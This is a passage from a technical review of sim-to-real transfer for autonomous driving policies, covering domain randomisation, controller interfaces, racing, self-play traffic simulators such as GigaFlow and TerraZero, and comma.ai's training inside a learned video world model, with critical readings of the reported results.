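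*Race to Recovery* randomises only the steering lag, the limits on steering rate and acceleration, and the four tyre parameters that affect the motion most. When engineers can measure a quantity, they do better to simulate the measured value than to randomise it. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023), which flew a racing drone, measured the real drone's delay, used the same delay in training, and randomised only what it could not identify well, such as air drag. Real drives in *Sim-to-real transfer of active suspension control using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) also confirmed that it is important to include actuator delays in training.

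### Giving the vehicle to a separate controller

Developers can also leave vehicle-specific details out of the policy. Huang and colleagues' policy outputs a desired curvature and a desired speed of up to 35 kilometres an hour. Software on the vehicle converts the curvature to a wheel angle using the arctan formula and the vehicle's wheelbase. It controls speed with a PID controller, which sets throttle and brake from the current speed error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. To move the policy from the simulated car to the van, the team changed five numbers: the wheelbase, the maximum wheel angle and the three PID settings. Calibration, including the camera, took about half an hour.

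With this interface, the policy can no longer make the quick, fine corrections it could make with direct control of the pedals, because the controller takes time to reach the requested speed. Curvature commands also transfer only within the range that both vehicles can manage. By the arctan formula, the simulated car at full lock could turn on a radius of about 1 metre, while the van needs 4.6 metres. The formula also assumes that the tyres do not slip.

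Steinecker and colleagues go further by having the policy drive a virtual car, which uses the same bicycle model as in training and so responds to the policy's commands in the same way. The real car only has to follow the virtual one.

The team first trained a policy in simulation to follow paths smoothly. They then trained a second network to reproduce its driving as a plan, consisting of 40 pairs of acceleration and steering rate for the next 4 seconds. Every tenth of a second, the software applies the first pair to the virtual car. The real car aims for the place where the virtual car was one step earlier. A standard path-following controller handles the steering, and the acceleration is

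a_real = a_virtual + 1.5 × (position error) + 1.0 × (speed error).

The virtual car waits for one step if the real car falls too far behind, and takes two steps at once if the real car gets ahead. It can do this because the network supplies a plan and not just the next command.

Steinecker and colleagues tested the method with a real car on a 1.9-kilometre route in a closed, paved test area, at speeds up to about 40 kilometres an hour. The car's average error was 2.9 centimetres sideways and 6.8 centimetres lengthways. The largest errors, 18.5 and 50 centimetres, occurred as the car set off.

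The sideways figure is impressive, but the lengthways one makes the tracking look a little better than it was, because the target waits for the car. Both figures measure how closely the real car followed the virtual one. The team did not analyse how well the policy drove. They suggest that the method is robust to changes in tyres, friction and weather, which is plausible at moderate speeds, but they tested it on only one surface. They expect it to fail in a drift, where the virtual car can follow paths that the real one cannot.

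### Sim2Real-AD: from CARLA to a Ford van

The van project, Sim2Real-AD, had to handle the observation and dynamics gaps together. During training, the reward came partly from vision-language models, which score how well a scene matches a description such as "clear road". The van does not need these models when it drives.

Huang and colleagues trained the policy for a million steps with exact overhead maps and the curvature-and-speed interface, then for another half a million steps with maps computed from a simulated front camera. An earlier attempt to introduce the interface and the computed maps at the same time had been unstable. To compute a map, a network labels every pixel of the camera image, and a projection that assumes flat ground turns the labels into an overhead view 20 metres square.

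These maps match the exact maps poorly. On 200 simulated frames, the intersection over union was 0.35 for the road and below 0.01 for lane markings, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. The policy was therefore learning to drive from maps that showed other road users in roughly the right area but seldom in their exact positions.

The team tested the policy in CARLA on ten new routes in the town where it had trained:

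| Configuration | Success rate | Collisions per route | Average distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact maps, direct control | 0.57 | 0.20 | 187 |
| Exact maps, curvature and speed | 0.37 | 0.30 | 118 |
| Camera maps, curvature and speed | 0.27 | 0.30 | 100 |
| Direct transfer: camera maps without retraining, direct control | 0.20 | 0.20 | 84 |

The new action interface alone lowered performance by 20 percentage points. It could not help here because the vehicle was still CARLA's own car. For the same reason, the 0.20 for direct transfer measures only the harm done by unfamiliar maps, not how the original policy would perform on a van.

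The full system's advantage over direct transfer is also slight. Its success rate of 0.27 is 8 successes in 30 drives, all by a policy from one training run, and direct transfer's 0.20 would be 6. Direct transfer had fewer collisions. Of the full system's 22 failures, 13 were red-light violations and 9 were collisions. The red-light violations are unsurprising because traffic lights are barely visible in the maps.

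Huang and colleagues put two other policies through the same process, and one of them shows how misleading a collision rate can be. This policy had learned from a hand-written reward. Over the stages of training, its collision rate fell from 0.85 to 0.33, but its average trip shrank from 320 metres to 72 and its collisions per kilometre rose from 11.3 to 25.7. The team attributes the lower collision rate largely to shorter, more cautious trips.

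The real trials took place on 23 December 2025 on two streets in Madison, Wisconsin. The van had to follow a car, get past a static obstacle such as a parked vehicle, and respond properly to a stop sign, with a pedestrian near the crossing in some trials. It attempted each task 20 times, with no training on real driving. The software capped its speed at 15 kilometres an hour, and it typically drove at about 4 to 11 kilometres an hour (1 to 3 metres per second).

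The policy completed 18 of 20 attempts at car-following, 16 of 20 at the second task and 15 of 20 at the stop sign. The safety driver intervened in 4 of the stop-sign attempts, and in the other unfinished attempt the van stayed safe but did not finish the task. A comparison policy trained with a simpler vision-language reward completed 14, 5 and 2, and needed 16 interventions at the stop sign. The difference in car-following could be due to chance, but the other two differences are too large to be explained that way.

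A policy trained in CARLA drove a full-size van, slowly and on simple tasks. It is less clear how much the policy contributed to the van's stopping. When the team replayed recorded camera frames through the policy, a pedestrian hazard lowered its requested speed only from 32.4 to 30.0 kilometres an hour. Both figures are about twice the speed cap, so that reduction would not have slowed the van. The published control loop also includes an emergency brake for obstacles within a set radius. However, replaying single frames is only a rough guide to live driving, and the comparison policy failed at the stop sign even though it ran with the same safety software.

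The success rates were 75 to 90 percent on the road and 27 percent in simulation. Their ratio, a retained performance of about 300 percent, is meaningless because the simulated routes had dense traffic and signals, while the real tasks were short and took place on straight or gently curving streets. Huang and colleagues also tested the policy in four CARLA towns where it had not trained, and its success rate was between 0 and 10 percent. The original version, with exact maps and direct control, did equally badly. They conclude that transfer to a new vehicle and transfer to new streets are separate problems, and that their method addresses only the first.

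### Does the guarantee guarantee anything?

Huang and colleagues support the system with a theorem. It states that the policy's expected total reward on the real vehicle is at least its total in simulation minus three losses. These come from errors in the map, errors in following the requested path, and the remaining difference between the maps in training and those on the road. The last loss is at most

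2 × Rmax × d / (1 − γ)².

Here Rmax is the largest possible reward per step, and γ again discounts later rewards. The distance d between the two sets of maps runs from 0, if they are statistically identical, to 1, if they never overlap. If d = 0.01 and a map is equally likely to come from the simulator or the van, the best possible guesser identifies its source correctly 50.5 percent of the time. Maps of CARLA's streets and of Madison in December are unlikely to be nearly that similar.

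Even so, the bound is uninformative when d = 0.01, rewards are between 0 and 1, and γ = 0.99. The permitted loss is 2 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 200, but the highest total the policy could ever collect is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. With the γ of 0.98 that the team used in training, both are 50, so the bound is still uninformative. It becomes informative only when d is below (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.5% for γ = 0.99 and 1% for γ = 0.98.

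One step in the proof also wrongly treats the mismatch in the worst single situation as no larger than the mismatch over all situations together. The inequality should be reversed. Maps can be badly wrong in a rare situation, such as low sun on a wet road, while the overall mismatch stays small.

The division into three losses is still useful as a list of things to improve. For example, the term for path-following errors grows with the square of the speed. For the same error in curvature, the permitted sideways error is 11 times as large at 50 kilometres an hour as at 15, so slow trials are weak evidence about performance at ordinary urban speeds.

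### Racing at the limit of grip

*Simulation Priors for Rapid Adaptation in Model-Based RL for Autonomous Racing* (Remonda, Xi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gran Turismo Sophy, a reinforcement-learning policy, outran the world's best human players of the racing game Gran Turismo after 45,000 hours of driving. In *Comparing driving behavior of humans and autonomous driving*, Remonda, Veas and colleagues (2021) also trained a policy that beat human drivers in a professional racing simulator. Both are remarkable results about learning to race, but each policy raced under the physics it had trained on, so neither had to cross a dynamics gap.

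Racing makes that gap harder to close. Well below the limit of grip, slightly more steering corrects a car that runs slightly wide, but at the limit more steering produces no more turning, so a small error in the simulated tyres can end in a spin. Maghsoumi and Fallah describe abrupt changes from stable driving to oscillation or loss of control, as well as a "performance flip", in which the best policy in simulation does worse than other policies on the real car, typically because it has exploited something unrealistic in the simulator.

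Simulated lap times did not predict which policy would be faster on the real 1:43-scale car. Chisari and colleagues tested two policies that both averaged 9.8 seconds a lap in simulation, but on the real track one took 11.43 seconds and the other 13.18. The faster policy was trained with a direct penalty on rapid changes in steering and throttle. Such changes shift the car's weight between its wheels, an effect the simulator left out.

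A conventional controller, which plans ahead using a mathematical model of the car, averaged 10.57 seconds a lap. The simulator-trained policy was 8 percent slower but spent less time outside the track limits, at 1.07 seconds a lap compared with the controller's 1.53. After three more hours of learning on the real car, the policy lapped in 11.01 seconds and was outside the limits for only 0.44 seconds.

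Results from other small cars are consistent with this. The policy in *RLPP* (2025) adds learned corrections to a simple path-following controller. With no real-world training, it improved that controller's best lap time by 6.37 percent, but this closed only about half of the gap to the best model-based methods. *Drive Fast, Learn Faster* (2025) trained a policy directly on a 1:10-scale car, without a simulator. The policy lapped up to 11.5 percent faster than a strong model-based controller. At this scale, crashes are cheap enough that practice on the real car can replace simulation.

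Remonda and colleagues at Toyota Research Institute and the University of California San Diego used simulation only as a starting point for driving a full-size race car. They trained a network to predict how a car moves and what reward it will receive, using data from a simple physics model and from Assetto Corsa, a commercial racing simulator. They then mixed in data from the real car, with labels to show the source. When choosing what to do next, the system penalises actions for which its estimates of future reward disagree, which keeps it away from manoeuvres whose outcomes it predicts poorly.

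The team ran the car on an oval track in four sessions of eight attempts, adding the real data from each session to the training set for the next:

| Real driving data before the session | Successful attempts | Best valid time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 minutes | 3 of 8 | none |
| 18 minutes | 5 of 8 | 51.43 |
| 39 minutes | 6 of 8 | 50.18 |
| 44 minutes | 8 of 8 | 49.55 |

The model-based reference controller took 52.47 seconds. The 49.55-second time is the best of eight attempts, whereas the reference time seems to come from a single run, so the true advantage may be smaller than 2.9 seconds. The average speed in the last session was about 55 kilometres an hour. All the driving was on one track and one surface, with no opponents.

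Neither source of data was enough by itself. With 11 minutes of real driving, the car failed most of its attempts. When the team left out the simulated data, the car drove so erratically that they stopped the test for safety. Real driving made up only about 1 percent of the training data in the last session, but adding it made the previously unreliable car finish every attempt.

This was not zero-shot transfer. Remonda and colleagues cite an earlier project by Djeumou and others that achieved zero-shot transfer for drifting, in which the driver deliberately keeps the tyres sliding. But its simulator was a neural network that had learned the car's behaviour from real driving data.

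## Learning to deal with other road users through self-play

Driving on a street, unlike driving alone on a racetrack, involves other people who react to the car, so a policy needs simulated drivers that respond roughly as people do. Engineers can measure a van's wheelbase with a tape, but they have no comparable way to check a simulated driver, which makes the behaviour gap the hardest of the three gaps to close.

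### Three kinds of simulated traffic

Developers fill their simulators with replayed recordings, vehicles that follow simple rules, or learned agents. Each can teach a bad habit.

Replayed vehicles move realistically but never react. If the policy stops earlier than the person in the recording did, the car behind may drive into it. A policy trained this way cannot learn that signalling and moving over slightly will often persuade someone to make room. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026), policies trained only against replayed traffic caused collisions in 0.2 to 0.3 percent of tests with replayed traffic, but in 0.8 to 1.2 percent of tests where copies of the policy drove all the vehicles.

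The usual rule-follower is the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, which sets a car's acceleration to

a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²].

Here a is the car's maximum acceleration, v its speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s\* the gap it tries to keep. At half the target speed and twice the intended gap, the bracket is 1 − 0.06 − 0.25 = 0.69, so the car speeds up. If another car cuts in and leaves half the intended gap, the last term rises to 4 and the bracket falls to about −3, so the car always brakes at about three times its maximum acceleration. A policy trained among such cars can learn that cutting in is safe, but a real driver who is looking at a phone may not brake in time.

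Some learned agents are neural networks that imitate recorded traffic. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of these react little to the car being trained, or react less sensibly as a simulation goes on. In self-play, the other vehicles are instead copies of the policy being trained, so the traffic improves as the policy does, and nobody has to design harder training scenarios. However, the policy can come to rely on others to cooperate. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes a self-play policy that pulled out to pass a vehicle and met one of CARLA's rule-following cars coming the other way. Both braked in time, but then neither did anything to clear the road.

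Self-play isn't automatically better than training one car in a good mixture of the older kinds of traffic. *DriveZero* (2026) compared the two approaches and reports that four self-play versions averaged between 92.2 and 93.1 over six closed-loop tests. These results were comparable to the single-car version's, although the self-play versions trained for twice as many updates.

### How GigaFlow works

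The best-known self-play driver comes from Apple. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) built a simulator called GigaFlow that represents the positions and shapes of roads and road users, without images. The software stretches, skews and mirrors eight maps, which have 136 kilometres of drivable lanes in total, to make 128 variants. It places up to 150 road users at random on a map and gives each a destination, often with a few points to pass through on the way.

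Each road user receives a reward for reaching its goals and penalties for things such as collisions, leaving the road, harsh braking and running red lights. The software randomises most of the weights on these terms separately for each driver. For example, the penalty for a collision is α + 0.1v, where v is the speed in metres per second and α is a random number between 0 and 3. Reaching a goal earns 1, so a crash at 10 metres per second cancels out the reward for one goal for the most reckless drivers and four goals for the most careful. Some drivers will run a red light if it saves time, and a few will drive against the traffic.

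A driver observes its own weights but not anyone else's, so it cannot tell whether an approaching car will give way. This uncertainty is GigaFlow's main protection against relying too much on cooperation. The team also programmed up to 5 percent of drivers to be occasionally blind to other vehicles, and up to 10 percent to brake sharply for no reason. The policy does not learn from the trajectories of these drivers, but it has to share the road with them.

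A single network with six million adjustable numbers controls every road user. Half of the numbers form the policy, which chooses among 12 combinations of changes in forward and sideways acceleration, and half form a "critic" that predicts how much reward will follow from a given situation. Because the road users' sizes are also random, the same network can act as a lorry, a car or a cyclist. Its pedestrians are less convincing because they move like very small cars. *SHRED* (2026), a newer self-play system, points out that all of GigaFlow's road users share the same vehicle dynamics.

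Most driving is uneventful, so the policy learns little from it. After each batch of experience, the software compares what happened with the critic's prediction and discards the roughly 80 percent of moments in which the action made almost no difference. When the team left out this filter in smaller training runs, the policy levelled off at a substantially lower score on one of the CARLA tests.

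The full run simulated 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. At the quoted cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, that comes to under $8,000.

Some skills appeared only late in this process, including merging, which the cars learned without scripted lessons. In one diagnostic scene, an accident closes all but one lane of a wide road. After a billion simulated steps, only cars already near the open lane got through. After 10 billion, cars from the far side sometimes got through, and after 100 billion every car did so reliably.

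### GigaFlow's test results

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested a single policy, without further training, on three sets of benchmarks:

| Test | GigaFlow | Best earlier policy |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Leaderboard 1.0 routes | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 94 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 |

All the scores are out of 100, but the benchmarks define good driving differently. Waymax has no official overall score, so the team devised one from progress, collisions and leaving the road. The underlying collision rates are clearer. GigaFlow's was 0.43 percent, against 4.59 percent for the best earlier policy in the table, which had learned by imitation.

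The nuPlan and Waymax scenes in these tests begin from recordings of real streets, but versions of the IDM then control the other vehicles, and nuPlan's pedestrians follow their recorded paths. None of these road users can respond as a person would, so the paper's description of its policy as driving "amidst human drivers" is generous.

The policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. By the team's own analysis, nine were unavoidable because of sensor noise or an invalid starting position, such as a road user appearing inside the car. In four, a pedestrian who could not react walked into the car, and in two, another vehicle ran a red light. In Waymax, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The team attributed 104 to the IDM vehicles, some of which swerved into the car, and 78 to scenes that began with a collision. They judged the other five avoidable and the policy's fault.

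The five avoidable, at-fault collisions occurred in eight-second scenarios that total 98 hours of driving, a rate of about one every 20 hours. The scenarios may be busier than average driving, so this rate isn't an estimate for ordinary roads. It is still useful to compare with the paper's most quoted figure, an average of 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

That figure comes entirely from simulation, and from an easier version of it. The team set every driver to be cautious, removed the random disturbances to vehicle response, used ordinary traffic lights and made each driver treat its car as 10 centimetres larger on every side. Under these conditions, the GigaFlow policy drove about 3 million kilometres per incident among copies of itself. For reference, the paper gives an average of about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash for American drivers. The two numbers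 are barely comparable, because American drivers share the road with other people rather than with cautious copies of the policy.

GigaFlow's eight maps are CARLA maps, and the CARLA tests take place in CARLA's towns, so the policy had very probably practised on distorted versions of the streets where it was tested. The CARLA results are therefore "zero-shot" only in the sense that the traffic and vehicle physics were new. The nuPlan and Waymax maps come from real cities, so those results are better evidence that the policy can handle unfamiliar streets.

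Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu in Estonia tried to reproduce the approach using a map of their city with 436 kilometres of lanes. Their networks were a tenth the size of GigaFlow's, and the better of their two drivers trained on 57 years of driving. It scored 29 on the Leaderboard routes, against GigaFlow's 93. Much of the shortfall came from traffic lights and stop signs, and some came from tight turns where the car stopped. The team suspects it stopped because their policies, unlike GigaFlow's, had never trained on CARLA's maps. The driver's rate of collisions with vehicles and pedestrians in CARLA was broadly similar to GigaFlow's, but in Waymax its collision rate was 2.2 percent, five times GigaFlow's. Avoiding other road users therefore seems fairly reproducible, at least in CARLA, even though the team did not reproduce GigaFlow's overall scores.

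### Why self-play can produce alien conventions

A player that beats every copy of itself is probably good at chess. Driving is different because drivers have to coordinate, and there is often more than one way to do so.

Suppose two cars meet on a narrow, unmarked road. If both pull to their right, or both to their left, they pass and each scores 1. Otherwise they crash and each scores −1. When a fraction p of drivers pull right, pulling right earns on average

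p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

and pulling left earns 1 − 2p. Right is the better choice as soon as p is above one half. In self-play the other drivers are copies, so a chance preference for one side early in training makes that side pay better, which strengthens the preference. Training can end with everyone pulling right or everyone pulling left, and the score is perfect either way. A policy that has settled on the left will then crash into people who pull right.

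Most developers rule out this error by rewarding cars for following the lane direction. They seldom specify who goes first at a junction or how much room a pedestrian should get. Sisask and colleagues tested right of way in 63 scenes where two copies of their policy approached a junction or roundabout on a collision course, one on the main road and the other behind a line where it should give way. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59 percent of the scenes. When the team hid the line from the policy, its yielding behaviour changed in only one scene.

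At crossings, the policy stopped for 39 percent of waiting pedestrians. When the pedestrian was already walking, it usually drove just behind them, and in 15 percent of scenes it drove in front. Passing close behind someone is efficient if they keep walking, as the simulated pedestrians always did, but a real pedestrian might stop or step back.

These tests show that a rule drawn on the map has no effect if cars can avoid each other just as well without it. Self-play might still learn priority rules with a reward for stopping at the lines, which the team deliberately left out.

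Self-play policies also tend to hurry, because discounting makes an early arrival worth more. Cornelisse and colleagues found that their policy without human data finished its short trips in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for one given some human data. The faster policy mostly took the same route as the recorded human, but was far ahead.

### Adding thirty minutes of human driving

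Cornelisse and colleagues' remedy begins with an "anchor", a network that imitates a small sample of human driving. They freeze it and train a new policy by self-play, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. Training also penalises the policy for departing from the anchor, by an amount proportional to

D = Σ τ(action) × log[τ(action) / π(action)],

where τ is the probability the anchor gives an action and π is the probability the policy gives it. Suppose the anchor brakes 90 percent of the time in some situation and otherwise keeps going. If the policy brakes 80 percent of the time, D is about 0.04, but if it brakes only 10 percent of the time, D is 1.76. Small departures are cheap, so the policy can still improve on a clumsy anchor, while doing the opposite of what people do is expensive.

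The policy trained on 20 billion steps, about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. The team then tested it in 10,000 new scenes among replayed human traffic:

| Human driving used | Method | At-fault collisions (%) | Left the road (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Self-play | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 minutes | Self-play with anchor | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 30 minutes | Self-play with anchor | 0.7 | 1.4 |
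| 3 hours | Self-play with anchor | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 30 hours | Self-play with anchor | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 52 days | Imitation | 1.6 | 1.1 |

Half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, and more data brought little or no further benefit. The remaining collisions were also milder. Without human data, about 50 of the policy's collisions changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles an hour, the level above which serious injuries become much more likely. Anchoring the policy to human data reduced that number to about one.

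The last column, which the paper's summary does not dwell on, shows that the policy left the road about twice as often with the anchor. Counting all failures equally, this offsets more than half of the reduction in collisions. I don't think it cancels the result, since hitting someone is usually worse than clipping a kerb, but it does make the improvement smaller than the collision rate alone suggests.

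"Thirty minutes" also understates the human contribution, because the training scenes took their starting positions and destinations from recorded traffic, so the policy practised in situations that people had been in. On the 200 hardest scenes, its at-fault rate rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 percent, partly because replayed cars sometimes cut in and left it almost no room to escape. Cornelisse and colleagues say it is still unknown how far performance among replayed and IDM traffic carries over to the road.

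### Moving a policy to another city

Roads and driving conventions differ between cities. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tried to adapt a policy from Boston to Singapore, where people drive on the left, without using any recordings of Singaporean driving. Their method, NOMAD, starts with a policy that imitates Boston drivers and builds a simulator from Singapore's lane map, speed limits and approximate traffic density. It then trains the policy in that simulator by self-play, while keeping it close to the original Boston policy.

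The Boston policy reached its goal in 42 percent of test scenes when used in Singapore without adaptation. After a billion steps of practice, versions of the NOMAD policy reached it in 87 to 94 percent. Their driving also became more human-like, with the score rising from 0.68 to about 0.76 on a 0-to-1 measure of how well simulated motion matches recorded human motion. A policy that imitated 3,200 recorded Singapore scenes did worse than the NOMAD versions, reaching its goal in 55 percent of scenes and scoring 0.70 for realism.

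The breakdown of failures suggests that most of this improvement came from handling Singapore's road layout rather than from learning local behaviour. Failures that involved leaving the road fell from 36.0 to 0.9 percent of scenes, and those in which the car ran out of time fell from 20.5 to 6.5 percent. Failures involving a collision were never common, and fell from 3.9 to 0.7 percent.

The policy being tested controlled every moving vehicle, so the test couldn't have revealed much about Singapore's drivers. It tested whether copies of the Boston policy could deal with each other on Singapore's streets. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues do not claim that the policy is ready for the road. They acknowledge that a map does not capture local driving culture, and that their realism measure does not directly assess horns or courtesy gestures.

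They also tried leaving out parts of the method. Agents trained by self-play in Singapore without the human anchor reached nearly all their goals but drove less realistically. Extra self-play in Boston helped only a little in Singapore, so the team concluded that self-play has to use the target city's map.

### TerraZero and mixed traffic

Wu and colleagues at Applied Intuition reach a different conclusion about maps. Their simulator, TerraZero, takes real road layouts from recorded datasets but discards the recorded driving. When they trained separate policies on different cities and datasets, each policy's score depended mainly on where they tested it and hardly at all on where it had trained. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that TerraZero randomises the vehicles, rewards, traffic and signals on every map, whereas the Boston practice in NOMAD used recorded scenes with one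 fixed reward. A policy trained on enough variety may need less training on the local map.

TerraZero also differs from GigaFlow by mixing self-play with scripted road users. Some cars follow the IDM in a default, assertive or cautious style, and may change style partway through. Others use a stronger rule-based planner. The software also adds roadworks, crashed cars, parked lorries and pedestrians who cross the road away from crossings. Wu and colleagues argue that a policy surrounded only by copies of itself can settle into perfectly symmetrical solutions, and that scripted traffic prevents this because it can't adopt the policy's conventions.

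The planner's network has about 3.5 million parameters. On nuPlan it scored 94.2, slightly above GigaFlow's 93.8, but unlike GigaFlow it had trained on nuPlan's maps. Its performance was more impressive on InterPlan, a benchmark that adds roadworks, accidents, jaywalkers and difficult lane changes to nuPlan scenes. TerraZero scored 70.9 on InterPlan's 80 scenes, compared with 63.7 for the best earlier planner, and 71.3 on a larger set of 335 scenes.

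Wu and colleagues point out that those situations closely resemble the ones TerraZero generates for training. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how the policy would handle a rare event that nobody had thought to script. Practising such situations is still a legitimate way to prepare for rare events, and driving instructors do it too. The policy's lowest component score was 67 out of 100, for progress along the route, so it usually failed in these scenes by getting stuck or driving too slowly rather than by crashing.

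### Does self-play need human data?

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues argue for self-play at large scale. Their policy beat specialist systems on several benchmarks without training on any recorded human driving, and it learned to merge simply through continued practice. It scored 0.62 on the realism measure, better than several systems trained on human data, while the recorded drivers scored 0.72. TerraZero raised the self-play score to 0.63. On this view, policies don't need human recordings, which are an expensive source of training data because they contain so few dangerous moments.

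The argument for using human data is that a policy can maximise its reward without being predictable to people. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play policies on real roads. It anchors its policy to a large model trained on recorded traffic, much as Cornelisse and colleagues anchor theirs to a half hour of human data.

Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches on a later version of the realism test. For vehicles, TerraZero scored 0.740 and *SPACeR* 0.741, but TerraZero's vehicles collided in 0.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.6 percent for *SPACeR*'s. For pedestrians and cyclists, *SPACeR*, the human-anchored system, was clearly more realistic, scoring 0.729 to TerraZero's 0.688. This makes sense if lanes and traffic rules already determine much of what a car does, while a map and a simple reward determine little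 about how someone crosses a street.

Policies trained with "no human data" also depend on a good deal of human knowledge. GigaFlow's reward has nine terms, including ones for staying centred in the lane and stopping at red lights, and its designers chose the range of driving styles. Cornelisse and colleagues removed nearly all of that, which is partly why their policy without human data drove so strangely. Developers therefore have to supply human conventions, either by writing them into the reward or by letting the policy learn them from recordings. Scale seems to be enough for learning to avoid collisions but not for choosing among several safe conventions, and for that, half an hour of recordings may take less work than months of adjusting rewards. Even Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, who trained GigaFlow's policy without human data, propose combining self-play with recorded scenarios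 as one way to bridge simulation and reality.

### Self-play on public roads

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a self-play policy driving a full-size vehicle on public roads. GigaFlow's developers say their work took place entirely in simulation and largely left out perception. Sisask and colleagues intend to deploy a policy in Tartu, but consider its collision rate too high. They also note that it was trained with perfect knowledge of its surroundings, whereas a real car's view is often blocked. Rowe and colleagues' Gigapixel policy and *TerraTransfer* (2026), which builds on TerraZero, remove one obstacle by connecting self-play to cameras.

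Self-play has come closest to road use in lorries. PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using self-play traffic to generate merges, cut-ins and near-misses from which the company's SuperDrive system learns. PlusAI can make the traffic harder, for example by instructing 60 percent of the simulated vehicles to change lanes at once. SuperDrive also learns from more than 7 million miles of expert human driving, and a separate safety layer checks its planned paths for collisions. PlusAI says the system's safety is "moving beyond human capability", but gives no road results that support this or show how much self-play contributes compared with the human data and the safety layer.

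## Training inside simulators learned from real driving video

Self-play policies train in worlds that engineers have drawn by hand or simplified to boxes, and developers have to connect the policies to cameras afterwards. A learned simulator, often called a world model, is instead a neural network trained on recorded driving video. It generates what the cameras would record next, given the latest frames and the car's motion, so a policy can drive inside the generated video in a closed loop.

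The fullest public account of this method comes from comma.ai, which sells a $999 windscreen device. The device connects to the car's electronics and runs openpilot, the company's open-source driver-assistance software. According to 凤凰网's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), a Chinese article about the company, openpilot controls both steering and speed in some cars. In others it only steers, and the manufacturer's adaptive cruise control handles following and braking. The driver must always supervise it.

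### Why copying recorded driving drifts off course

The company began in 2016 with plain imitation, training a network to predict a person's steering angle from the camera image. In *Imitation Learning* (geohot, 2023), its founder, George Hotz, recalls that the car drove for perhaps ten seconds, then drifted to one side of the lane.

Small errors accumulate in any policy trained by imitation, and a lane-keeping policy can also learn from human drivers to leave them uncorrected. Most people driving 20 centimetres left of the lane's centre on a long straight road do not bother to correct their position, so the recording pairs an off-centre view with straight steering. A network trained on many such recordings learns to go straight wherever it is in the lane. When wind or a steering delay then pushes the car a little further out, the network has no training examples of steering back.

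For several years comma.ai worked around this problem by detecting the lane lines and steering between them. Its head of autonomy, Schäfer, writes in *Autonomy* that steering learned without lane lines became an option in March 2021 and the default in July 2022. comma.ai trained those policies in a simulator that could render the road from the wrong position and provide the correct action there.

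### Reprojecting recorded images

That simulator did not generate new video. It reprojected recorded images, which means estimating how far away each pixel is, placing the pixels as points in space, and drawing them again from a slightly different camera position. If the camera moves sideways by t metres, a point d metres ahead shifts across the image by

f × t / d pixels,

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 500 and a shift of half a metre, a parked car 10 metres ahead moves 25 pixels. If the software wrongly puts the parked car at 12 metres, it moves it 21 pixels, and few people would notice. For a shift of 4 metres the figures are 200 and 167, so the car is 33 pixels out of place.

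Some faults would remain even with better depth estimates. The software has to fill in whatever the original camera could not see, such as the pavement behind a parked van, and reflections and headlights at night do not behave like points at a fixed depth. According to the companion post to *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, comma.ai therefore usually kept the simulated car within 4 metres of the recorded one. Even then, a policy could cheat by inferring its position from flaws in the image.

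The limit makes speed especially hard to learn. A policy that drives 1 metre per second slower than the recorded driver is 4 metres behind after four seconds, and the simulation has to stop. In *openpilot 0.11* (2026), comma.ai says this short range is why its earlier policies did not reliably settle at a reasonable speed on motorways.

Reprojection also shares the weakness of replayed traffic, in that other drivers never react to what the policy does.

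### Generating the next frame

A learned simulator replaces the geometry with prediction. In the version behind openpilot 0.11, one network first compresses the pictures from a wide and a narrow camera. Together they contain 196,608 numbers, which it reduces to 16,384. A second network, with 2 billion parameters, then predicts the next compressed frame. It does this by diffusion, starting from random noise and removing the noise in 15 steps. In symbols, it draws

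zₜ₊₁ from p(z | zₜ₋₉, …, zₜ, mₜ, z_future),

where z is a compressed frame and m is the car's motion. The last term, z_future, is unusual, and the recovery lessons depend on it.

The policy receives the new frame and outputs an acceleration and a curvature. These determine the car's next motion, and the simulator then generates another frame. The cycle repeats five times per simulated second, for up to seven seconds. During these drives, comma.ai also randomises the vehicle's response by adding steering errors, delays and errors in throttle and braking.

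The second network learned from 2.5 million minutes of video, or almost five years of driving. It is slow for a self-play simulator, generating 12.2 frames a second on one graphics processor, whereas Gigapixel's box world runs at 50,000 steps a second. Training on generated video therefore provides realistic images but much less practice in the same amount of time.

### How a future frame teaches recovery

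The policy also needs a source of correct actions to learn from. In comma.ai's system, this is the simulator's second network, which predicts a path for the car as well as the next frame, and the policy learns to copy that path. This is still imitation, but in situations that the policy's own driving has produced, much as Gigapixel's camera-based student learns from its teacher.

On its own, the predicted path would have the same defect as the early steering network, because it also comes from recordings of people who seldom needed to recover. comma.ai solves this with z_future, a second of video from later in the recording, which it calls an anchor. Suppose the recorded car is in the middle of its lane a few seconds from now, and the simulator has pushed the simulated car half a metre to the left. The network has to generate frames and a path that connect the two, and the only plausible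 path steers back to the right, a correction the person in the recording never made.

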